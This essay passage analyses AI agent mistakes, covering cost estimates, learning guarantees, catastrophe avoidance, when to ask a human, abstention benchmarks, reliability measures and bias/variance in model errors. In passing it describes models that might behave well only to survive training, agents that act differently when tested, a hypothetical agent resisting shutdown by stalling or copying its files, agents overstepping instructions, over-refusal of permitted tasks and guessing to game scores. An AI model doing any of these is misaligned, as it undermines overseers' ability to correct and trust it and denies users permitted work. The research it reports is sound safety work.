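Rough figures help with the less obvious decisions. Suppose the agent pays one £600 invoice in 200 twice. The bookkeeper catches 95% of these double payments and spends £10 worth of time on each refund. A double payment then costs 0.05 × £600 + 0.95 × £10 = £39.50 on average, or about 20p per invoice processed, so paying someone £2 per invoice to check them all beforehand would be a waste. But if one message in 50 about new bank details comes from a fraudster, acting on a message without checking it costs £160 on average, while a phone call to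 the supplier costs perhaps £3. The firm should block payments to a new account until someone has called the supplier.

### What counts as an error for a learning agent

These estimates assume that the designer knows roughly how often the agent goes wrong. That is harder to know if the agent is still learning, since it keeps encountering new situations after its initial training. Researchers can often prove that a learner will make only a limited number of mistakes, but Paul Christiano (2016) points out in *Handling adversarial errors* that these proofs count an output as a mistake only if it leads to a lower payoff than the learner could have had. The proofs therefore don't limit the number of bad decisions that do not lower the payoff.

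This resembles the definition of a harmless mistake, but the payoff here is whatever the learner's feedback measures, so a decision can hurt somebody without lowering the payoff if nobody scores it. Suppose overseers check 1% of decisions, chosen at random. An agent that has misunderstood something will make, on average, 99 bad decisions before one brings negative feedback. A proof that it makes at most ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If the overseers stop giving feedback once they release the agent, it may repeat the same bad decision indefinitely.

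Christiano gives an example in which random checks are almost useless. An overseer asks a learner whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if it is consistent with the other two. The overseer then picks one half at random and checks that answer in the same way, and so on down to a single number, which a person can check by hand.

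Suppose the learner's only false belief is that 1 is prime. There are 1,007 primes in the range, so the right answer is "odd", but the learner counts one too many and answers "even". It answers "odd" for the lower half, which contains 550 primes but 551 by its count, and "odd" for the upper half, which contains 457. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so its answers are consistent. The overseer discovers the error only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which happens about one time in 8,000.

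Christiano concludes that overseers need a way to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it. The plumbing firm, for example, would do better to review every message that mentions a smell than to review 1% of all messages.

He also thinks designers should try to build systems that survive a few "adversarial" errors, meaning errors that happen at the worst possible moments. This is mostly a precaution, since nobody can say much about when a learner's errors will occur. But he describes how training could produce errors with such bad timing. Training selects models that perform well, and a model might perform well only to survive training, then behave differently when the stakes are high. Continued feedback limits how often it can do this, but whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a few errors can do.

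### When no single decision matters much

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When the system meets something unfamiliar, it may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

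Formally, let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter if the system behaves well afterwards, and let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a result. The aim is to keep the system's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with a system that has the right goals, below a constant times ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose a decision can lose at most £1, the delay is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions, the limit on the total loss is £10,000, which guarantees nothing because 10,000 decisions could not lose more than that. After a million decisions the limit is £100,000, or 10p per decision, and after 100 million it falls to 1p per decision. The total loss may keep growing, so the guarantee allows harmful mistakes forever as long as the average loss per decision keeps falling.

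This kind of guarantee would suit mistakes like misdirected emails and badly timed visits, but it holds only if the system cannot interfere with its own retraining and the trainers have a good measure of how well each decision turned out. It has been proved only for a mathematically convenient class of learning problems. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but cannot prove it.

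A system can still be unsafe when the stakes are low in this sense. Christiano describes a world in which any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things can still go badly wrong there if people cannot understand the pieces, because retraining corrects only the errors that show up in the feedback.

### When one mistake is too many

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A low average loss is therefore not enough. He proposes to judge a learner by its chance of causing a catastrophe and by how much reward it earns otherwise. The learner should do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

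The standard concerns decisions because a pedestrian can run in front of even the most careful driver. An episode counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in circumstances it could reasonably be expected to handle. Some condition like this is necessary because, as a reader's comment on the essay explains, no agent could be sure of avoiding a catastrophe if only the outcome counted and the environment could do anything.

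Since the agent cannot learn from real catastrophes, it has to learn from imaginary ones. During training, a judge can label any sequence of events as catastrophic or not, including sequences that never happened. In principle, the trainers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, penalise the agent for it, and repeat until they find no more. No computer could finish this search, so Christiano suggests training a second system to look for situations in which the agent fails. He does not think this would be enough by itself, because the second system may miss some of these situations, and a powerful agent's catastrophic action may look harmless to a human judge.

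Another approach is to let the agent ask a mentor for help while it works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. Small risks add up over many steps, so the total risk has to become small, not just the average risk per step. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate or face situations where it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

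The result is better if we also assume that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough for an agent to learn if no mistake were catastrophic, and that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent can then ask for help when its situation is unlike those it has already asked about. Plaut and colleagues prove that the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own and the rate at which it asks for help can both fall towards zero.

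In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards. They compare the agent's performance with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided counts against the agent. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero.

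These guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor and the measure of similarity. If the mentor would tell the gas customer to wait until Monday, the agent will learn to do the same. A message about a smell near the boiler may differ by one word from a message about a smell near the drain, so the measure of similarity needs to treat the two as very different.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

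Making one kind of mistake rarer often makes another more common. If the firm's agent treats every mention of a smell as a gas leak, it will miss few leaks but will often send engineers out for smells that come from drains. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, start from this problem. An agent judging uncertain evidence can respond to a danger that isn't there (a false alarm) or fail to respond to one that is (a miss).

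Haselton and Buss proposed their theory to explain how men and women misread each other's intentions, but they based it on a principle of engineering. If one error is worse than the other, a designer should build the system to favour the less serious one, even if it then makes more errors in total. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) gives the example of a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat is worse than keeping some chaff, the operator should turn the blower down, even though a higher speed would sort more of the material correctly.

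*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) sets the threshold for a response that gives complete protection as in the umbrella example, by dividing the loss from responding by the loss from the danger. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance that the noise came from a lion is more than 1%.

Nesse's inference that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms is right only for noises at the threshold. If the animal runs from 100 such noises, it uses 10,000 calories and avoids one attack on average, so it just breaks even. It will also run from noises that are much more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower. Better evidence reduces that share further. For example, a gas sensor in the customer's kitchen would let the firm send fewer engineers without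 missing more leaks.

McKay and Efferson stress that cautious behaviour does not require biased beliefs, because an agent with accurate credences and a low decision threshold will also raise many false alarms. Designers should normally adjust the threshold rather than the agent's beliefs, since the agent may use the same credence for several decisions. Suppose a message indicates a 2% chance of a gas leak. That is easily enough to justify sending an engineer, but not enough to justify ordering a new pipe. If the designer had built in caution by making the agent 60% confident of a leak, it might order the pipe as well.

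Biased beliefs may be useful to an agent with limited information or computing power. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) observe in *The evolution of error* that people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely mistake snakes for sticks. They suggest that evolution may have favoured biased beliefs because these were quicker or needed fewer biological resources than calculating the odds. A designer might accept a similar shortcut in a simple device that makes only one decision. The shortcut is a poor model for an agent that has the resources to keep its estimate of the danger separate from its decision about what to do.

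### When to act and when to ask

The same reasoning gives a rule for when an agent should ask a person before it acts. Suppose a right action gains 10. Asking first always leads to the right action but takes up somebody's time, so it yields 9. If a wrong action loses 90 and the agent is right with probability *p*, it should act alone when

10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) > 9

which means that *p* must be above 0.99. If a wrong action loses only 10, the condition is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 9, and the agent needs to be more than 95% confident.

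In general, the highest acceptable chance of error is the value lost by asking divided by the difference in value between a right action and a wrong one. Asking loses 1 here, and the difference is 100 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the limits are 1% and 5%. If the person were harder to reach, so that asking yielded only 5, the agent should act alone when it is more than 95% confident, even if a wrong action loses 90.

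An agent that follows the rule will ask about some tasks and not others. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks, and a mistake on any of them loses 90. It is 99.9% likely to be right on each of 900 tasks and 90% likely to be right on each of the other 100.

| Policy | Total value | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 8,910 | 10.9 |
| Always ask | 9,000 | 0 |
| Ask only about the 100 doubtful tasks | 9,810 | 0.9 |

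The best of these policies leaves about one serious mistake per 1,000 tasks. Never asking is the worst policy, because the losses from acting alone on doubtful tasks cancel out the gains.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that believes it is 99.5% likely to be right, but is right only 95% of the time, will act alone and gain an average of 5 per task instead of the 9 it would gain by asking. The rule also depends on how reliable the person is. If the person gives the right answer only 98% of the time, asking gains an average of 7, and the agent should act alone when its confidence is above 97%. If the person approves whatever the agent suggests, asking takes up their time without preventing any mistakes.

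The rule is impractical for the worst mistakes. If a wrong action is a million times worse than having to ask for approval, the agent should act alone only if its chance of error is below one in a million. Nobody could confirm such a low error rate without observing the agent in millions of similar cases. The designer should require approval for such an action however confident the agent is, or not give the agent the means to take it.

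### Getting an agent to stop

Many tests of AI agents discourage them from asking questions. If a finished task scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an agent that stops to ask gets nothing, so it does better on average by guessing, even when the guess is probably wrong. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call this incentive to proceed without justification "compliance bias". In one benchmark's database tasks, for example, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that looked it up.

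One proposal is informed abstention, in which an agent pauses before an action, says exactly what is missing, and takes a specific step to resolve it. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If it cannot tell whether its last action worked, it should make one limited check and hand the task to a person if it is still unsure. Before making a binding commitment that nobody has clearly approved, it should describe the action and ask for permission. The organisation using the agent, not the agent, should decide which actions need permission.

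Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 simulated scenarios involving staff records and computer systems. In 120, the agent lacked some information, confirmation or permission and was supposed to stop. In the other 24, it had everything it needed and was supposed to go ahead. They compared agents with no special policy, agents with written instructions to be careful, and agents whose actions had to pass a separate program that checked the conditions. For four of the seven models, the table shows the share of hazardous actions stopped, then the share of safe tasks completed.

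| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o stopped hazardous actions more often but refused nearly all the safe tasks, even though users had given permission. The separate check gave the best safety results for all seven models and let most of the safe tasks through. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 24 safe scenarios, each accounting for about four percentage points.

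About a tenth of the hazardous scenarios still did not count as stopped. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think this is because some agents refused before reaching the check, so the share of dangerous actions that went ahead may be lower. A check that stops 90% of hazardous actions is suitable for mistakes that somebody can repair, but it would not be enough to protect the plumbing firm's customers from bad advice about gas.

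### Matching the repair to the error

Someone has to repair the mistakes that the designer neither permits nor blocks. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and recommends tailoring recovery to the type of failure. In one of these papers, people thought a conversational agent less intelligent if it repeated itself or asked for clarification, and liked it less if it spoke out of turn. But incoherent replies could make it more likeable, because people found them funny. In another, failures to act damaged trust less than wrong actions did.

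These findings are about how people feel towards an agent, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake does. Customers may be more forgiving of an agent that fails to reply than of one that sends an engineer needlessly, but failing to reply is far more dangerous when there is a gas leak. The finding about clarification also raises a problem for the act-or-ask rule, because an agent that asks when it should may seem less capable than one that guesses.

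The advice about sharing the work of repair is more directly useful. When an agent misunderstood their wording, people most liked both sides to adapt. Their second choice was for the agent to do all the adapting, and their last was to do it all themselves. Zhu and colleagues also report that people can adjust to predictable errors but not to random ones. If the plumbing firm's agent always books visits an hour too early, the staff can correct for it until someone fixes the fault.

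### How often agents repair their own errors

Sometimes nobody needs to step in, because the agent will correct its own error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens by examining 1,259 runs in which AI agents used websites and desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, counting any incorrect state that could lead to failure, whether or not it did. In one run, an agent looking for flights from Seattle typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and eventually reopened the airline's site to try again.

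The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, without help. They repaired 659 of 1,202 on the mainly desktop tasks, but only 66 of 201 on a separate set of web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In 172 cases, the agent repaired the error without any visible sign of having noticed it, so a supervisor who steps in whenever an agent fails to acknowledge a mistake will sometimes do so unnecessarily.

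Duan and colleagues then compared repairs with results in the 727 runs that contained errors.

| Errors the agent repaired | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

In about one in five of the runs where the agent repaired nothing, it still completed the task, so none of the errors in those runs kept it from its goal. They may have wasted time or done harm that the test did not measure, but many errors that seem to need repair evidently do not. However, the agent still failed in 40% of the runs where it repaired every error. Repairing an error does not always undo its effects, and a run can also fail for reasons that the researchers did not record as errors.

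Runs in which the agent repaired only some of its errors turned out no better than runs in which it repaired none. One explanation is that a single serious error left unrepaired is enough to ruin a task, however many others the agent fixes. But the partly repaired runs must each have contained at least two errors, so their tasks may have been harder.

The same problem affects the whole comparison, which is only correlational. An easy task makes an agent more likely both to repair its errors and to finish, so the difference between 60.0% and 20.6% does not measure how much repairing errors would improve an agent's chances of finishing. To measure that, researchers would have to correct some errors chosen at random and leave the others alone, but Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any of the runs.

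Agents may also learn from their repairs. After an agent repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The difference could also be because some types of error are easy to repair every time.

The results may not hold for current agents. The agents tested ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, which are all older than GPT-6.1-sol, one of the models used to help label the errors. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%, so newer models may well repair more.

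On the desktop tasks, agents repaired 55% of their errors, and about half of those repairs took no more than two steps, so agents fixed roughly 27% of their errors within two steps. If stepping in costs £3 of a supervisor's time, waiting two steps first saves about 80p per error on average, and is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that.

A supervisor would do better if they could tell which errors the agent would repair. Duan and colleagues built a program, ReCoF, that predicts this from the agent's last few steps. It identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair, 64% for Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5, so a supervisor who relied on it would still miss many of the errors that the agent would not repair.

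Waiting makes sense only if the error can still be fixed two steps later. If the plumbing firm's agent has typed a customer's name into the wrong search box, its supervisor can leave it alone for a while. If the agent is about to send £8,000 to an account that nobody has checked, the supervisor should stop it immediately, even if it would probably have noticed the mistake itself.

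## Judging an agent by its mistakes

A supervisor can stop a bad payment by dealing with that one mistake, but deciding whether to keep using the agent also requires working out what its past mistakes imply about its future behaviour. Counting the mistakes is not enough, because the count depends on how the evaluator scores the agent, and the same error can have several causes.

### Scoring outcomes or steps

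Suppose the plumbing firm tests its agent with messages from suppliers about new bank details, and the agent updates the details without phoning anyone to check. When a message is genuine, the money still reaches the right account, so an evaluator who scores only outcomes will give the agent full marks. If one in 50 of these messages comes from a fraudster, a test with ten randomly chosen messages has about an 82% chance of containing no fraud, and the agent will probably get a perfect score. An evaluator who looks at the steps will notice the missing phone calls whether or not the test includes fraud.

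Scoring an agent's steps can mislead an evaluator who expects one particular route. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that must add input checks to a login form. In different runs it starts with the web page, the server or the tests, and all three orders can produce a working form. An evaluator who compared each run with a single reference solution would mark down at least two of the three. The foolish teacher in Turing's story about Gauss made the same mistake.

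The phone call matters because skipping it exposes the firm to fraud, whereas the order of the coding steps doesn't affect the form. It is therefore better to score steps by conditions that every acceptable route must meet. Rabanser and colleagues do this for customer service agents by searching the full record of each run for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, failures to verify the customer's identity, and exceptions that the customer talked the agent into making.

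The judge that does this checking is a language model, and it makes errors too. Its errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 contain a violation, and the judge catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. It will flag about 29 runs, and only nine of them will contain a violation. A person should read the flagged runs before blaming the agent.

An outcome score can be wrong because the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents were more accurate on the tasks they kept, and their confidence also looked better founded, since some agents had been scored as overconfident under the faulty key when they were sure of a right answer. Short factual questions have a similar problem. *Can Language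 Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer may fail to match the key only because nobody listed that wording.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests of language models reward guessing for the same reason that some tests discourage agents from asking questions. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". This scoring encourages wrong answers, whereas Turing asked people to forgive a machine's occasional ones. If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

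Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why models state falsehoods with such confidence. They propose that each question include a confidence target, *t*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a right answer gains one point and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

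*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper's list of examples has 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. A model that is 70% likely to be right expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should not. The rule for when an agent should act alone or ask a person works in the same way.

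In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test without mentioning how they would score the answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

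o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. GPT-5-mini also did not seem to have less knowledge. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had good reason to leave questions unanswered before, because attempting nearly all of them this time, about 62% of the total, raised its accuracy by only 6 points.

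Scoring by accuracy can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried a check in which a model answers each question twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. The table shows how this changed four models' accuracy and net score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones).

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Net score without check | Net score with check |
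|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5% | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7% | 14% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14% and lowered its right answers by only 7 percentage points. Because of that loss, a developer who wanted a high place in an accuracy ranking would still leave the check out. When the instructions explained the scoring, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model used the check to choose the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer.

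Stating the penalty also makes overconfidence easy to detect. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues admit that such tests differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a model how sure it should be. With a single penalty, all wrong answers also count equally, although inventing a meaning for an acronym does much less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift.

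Many of the best-known tests did not penalise wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues surveyed them in 2025. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Some evaluators now do penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with a penalty for wrong guesses, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now ranks models on it by a net score from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, the test also counts towards version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding false answers.

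Under a net score, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is better than zero, but still far too low for an agent that advises people about gas leaks.

### Measuring reliability

An average score, with or without a penalty, does not show whether anyone can predict which tasks an agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use twelve measures of reliability, which cover four properties and are based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

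| Property | What the measures compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, or when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and how well it does on both together |
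| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

One measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where each task is run several times and *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.2² = 0.04. A firm can give the first agent the six tasks it can do and give the rest to somebody else, but it can't divide the work this way with the second agent, which is equally likely to fail at any task.

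An agent that failed every task would also have a consistency of 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The experiments used only five runs per task, which makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. By chance, the second agent would often succeed four or five times on a task, or not at all, so its measured consistency would average about 0.23.

Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse. An agent that says it is 60% confident about every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. For that, it has to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. For example, it might say 90% for the tasks it goes on to complete and 20% for the ones it fails.

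The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. This score is left out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is also an average and can hide one too. An agent that deletes a customer database in one run out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in one run out of 25, so a firm should look at the worst violations separately.

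Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. One possible reason is that τ-bench gives an agent a small set of tools and a simulated customer, whereas GAIA has it use the open web, where more can go wrong.

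The measures did not improve together. Agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run, even with settings chosen to minimise randomness. They tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but some did much worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

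Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. These models can estimate how often they will fail but can't tell which tasks they will fail. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

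Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because current agents are far from perfect, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in how safely people can use them. An agent that always succeeded would not need these measures, since it would also be consistent and could safely be confident about everything. The argument seems right, although the size of the difference depends on the test. The researchers used two benchmarks and only one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and they obtained the confidence figures by asking each agent afterwards how sure it was. Consistency is also not always desirable, since someone who asks an agent for ideas does not want the same list every time.

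### Lack of skill or a different goal

Reliability measures show how often and how unpredictably an agent falls short, but not what it was trying to do. Suppose a courier always takes the river path, which is five minutes slower than the bridge. She may want to arrive quickly but be wrong about the times, or she may know the times and enjoy the river. A program could take the same path for a third reason. If its designer meant to give it the goal of arriving quickly but left out a minus sign, it would work out the times correctly and then choose the slowest route.

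For any behaviour, some utility function ranks what the agent does above every alternative, and by that standard the agent never makes a mistake. If we reverse the ranking, the same agent always does the worst thing it can. Both accounts predict the same choices in every possible situation, so watching the agent for longer can't help us choose between them.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot separate an agent's goal from its failings using behaviour alone, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. That preference does not rule out strange explanations such as "it wants to do whatever it does", which adds only a few words to a description of the behaviour. The explanation we would normally believe has to describe both a goal and the particular ways the agent falls short of it.

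An evaluator therefore has to make an assumption about how the agent's mistakes relate to its goal. One common assumption is that the agent errs at random, but less often when more is at stake. In a standard version, the odds that the agent picks the better of two options are *e*^(*bd*), where *d* is the difference in utility and *b* measures how carefully the agent chooses. If a courier takes the bridge nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so *bd* is about 2.2. This rules out the reversed goal as long as *b* is positive, but a careful courier with a slight preference for the bridge and a careless one with a strong preference could produce the same odds.

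The assumption also fails when mistakes are systematic. If the courier takes the river path every day because her map has the wrong distances, an evaluator who expects only random errors will conclude that she likes the river.

A more useful assumption is that new information changes what an agent believes but not what it wants. The evaluator can then give the courier a correct map. If she switches to the bridge, she probably wanted to arrive quickly all along. If she understands the map and still takes the river path, it is more likely than before that she has another aim. The assumption is reasonable for a courier with a map, but it may fail for an agent that learns from its tests or behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

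The people who build artificial agents can make many such changes, and they also know what they rewarded in training. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5-mini left most questions unanswered until it was instructed to guess, and then it answered almost all of them. An evaluator who saw only the first results could easily have mistaken caution for ignorance. But this access is not always enough. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had overstepped routine instructions in ways it could not fully explain.

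### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Running the same task many times gives an evaluator another kind of evidence. Suppose two agents estimate a quantity. One is always 3 too high. The other is 3 too high half the time and 3 too low the other half. Their average squared error is the same, 9, but for different reasons. Statisticians divide this error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

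Bias is how far the agent's average answer is from the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. The first agent has a bias of 3 and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 9.

An agent whose answers are always 3 too high needs a different remedy from one whose answers are equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Subtracting 3 from every answer makes the first agent perfect but doubles the second agent's mean squared error, because its answers are then either exactly right or 6 too low. Averaging nine independent attempts reduces the second agent's mean squared error from 9 to 1 but doesn't change the first agent's.

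Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this division to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. One fear is that a very capable system will consistently pursue the wrong goal, but it might instead be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the agent that is always 3 too high and 1 for the agent that is wrong in both directions.

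The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on repairing real software, and on questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes, such as asking how a model would respond to being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For software, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed. Multiple-choice answers have no distance between them, so for those questions they used a related formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options.

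Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be because hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. This is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it is already confused.

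The effect of size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn what to aim for before they learned to pursue it steadily.

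Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts reduced its variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as the theory predicts, and left its bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world can't always average this way, since it may not be able to undo one attempt before making another. Raising models' reasoning allowance reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of capable AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements give this limited support, because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when variance falls. If a model's squared bias drops from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its total error falls from 10 to 2, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Someone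 worried about either kind of failure should look at the amounts of bias and variance as well as the ratio.

Bias is also a poor sign of a wrong goal. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the right answer is 1. If it gave each wrong answer half the time, its average squared error was 2.5, of which 2.25 came from bias, so its error-incoherence was only 10%. But nobody would infer that the model had a goal of overcounting. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count, and a related model that spelled out the word while reasoning counted correctly.

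Conversely, an agent's actions can vary a lot while its goal stays the same. An agent that wants to avoid being switched off might argue on one occasion, stall on another and copy its files on a third. The open-ended safety questions had no correct answer to measure bias from, so Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these lists varied. That method would detect the agent's changes of tactic but not the goal behind them.

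Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias is defined only relative to a known target, and that in their tasks the training goal was probably close to the intended one. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people wanted. Greater capability may reduce the first part, and variance too, but it will not correct a badly chosen training goal, and the error that remained would then be mostly bias. Their results therefore give developers a reason to specify goals well, and not to assume that capable systems will be too disorganised to pursue a bad one.

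The division helps someone testing a particular agent mainly by suggesting what to try next. If the plumbing firm's agent books the same wrong day every time it runs a request, the cause is probably in its instructions, its calendar or its training. If it books a different wrong day each time, the firm can have it make the booking several times in a test calendar and use the day it picks most often. The pattern alone doesn't show what the agent was aiming for in either case.

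### Mistakes and the appearance of agency

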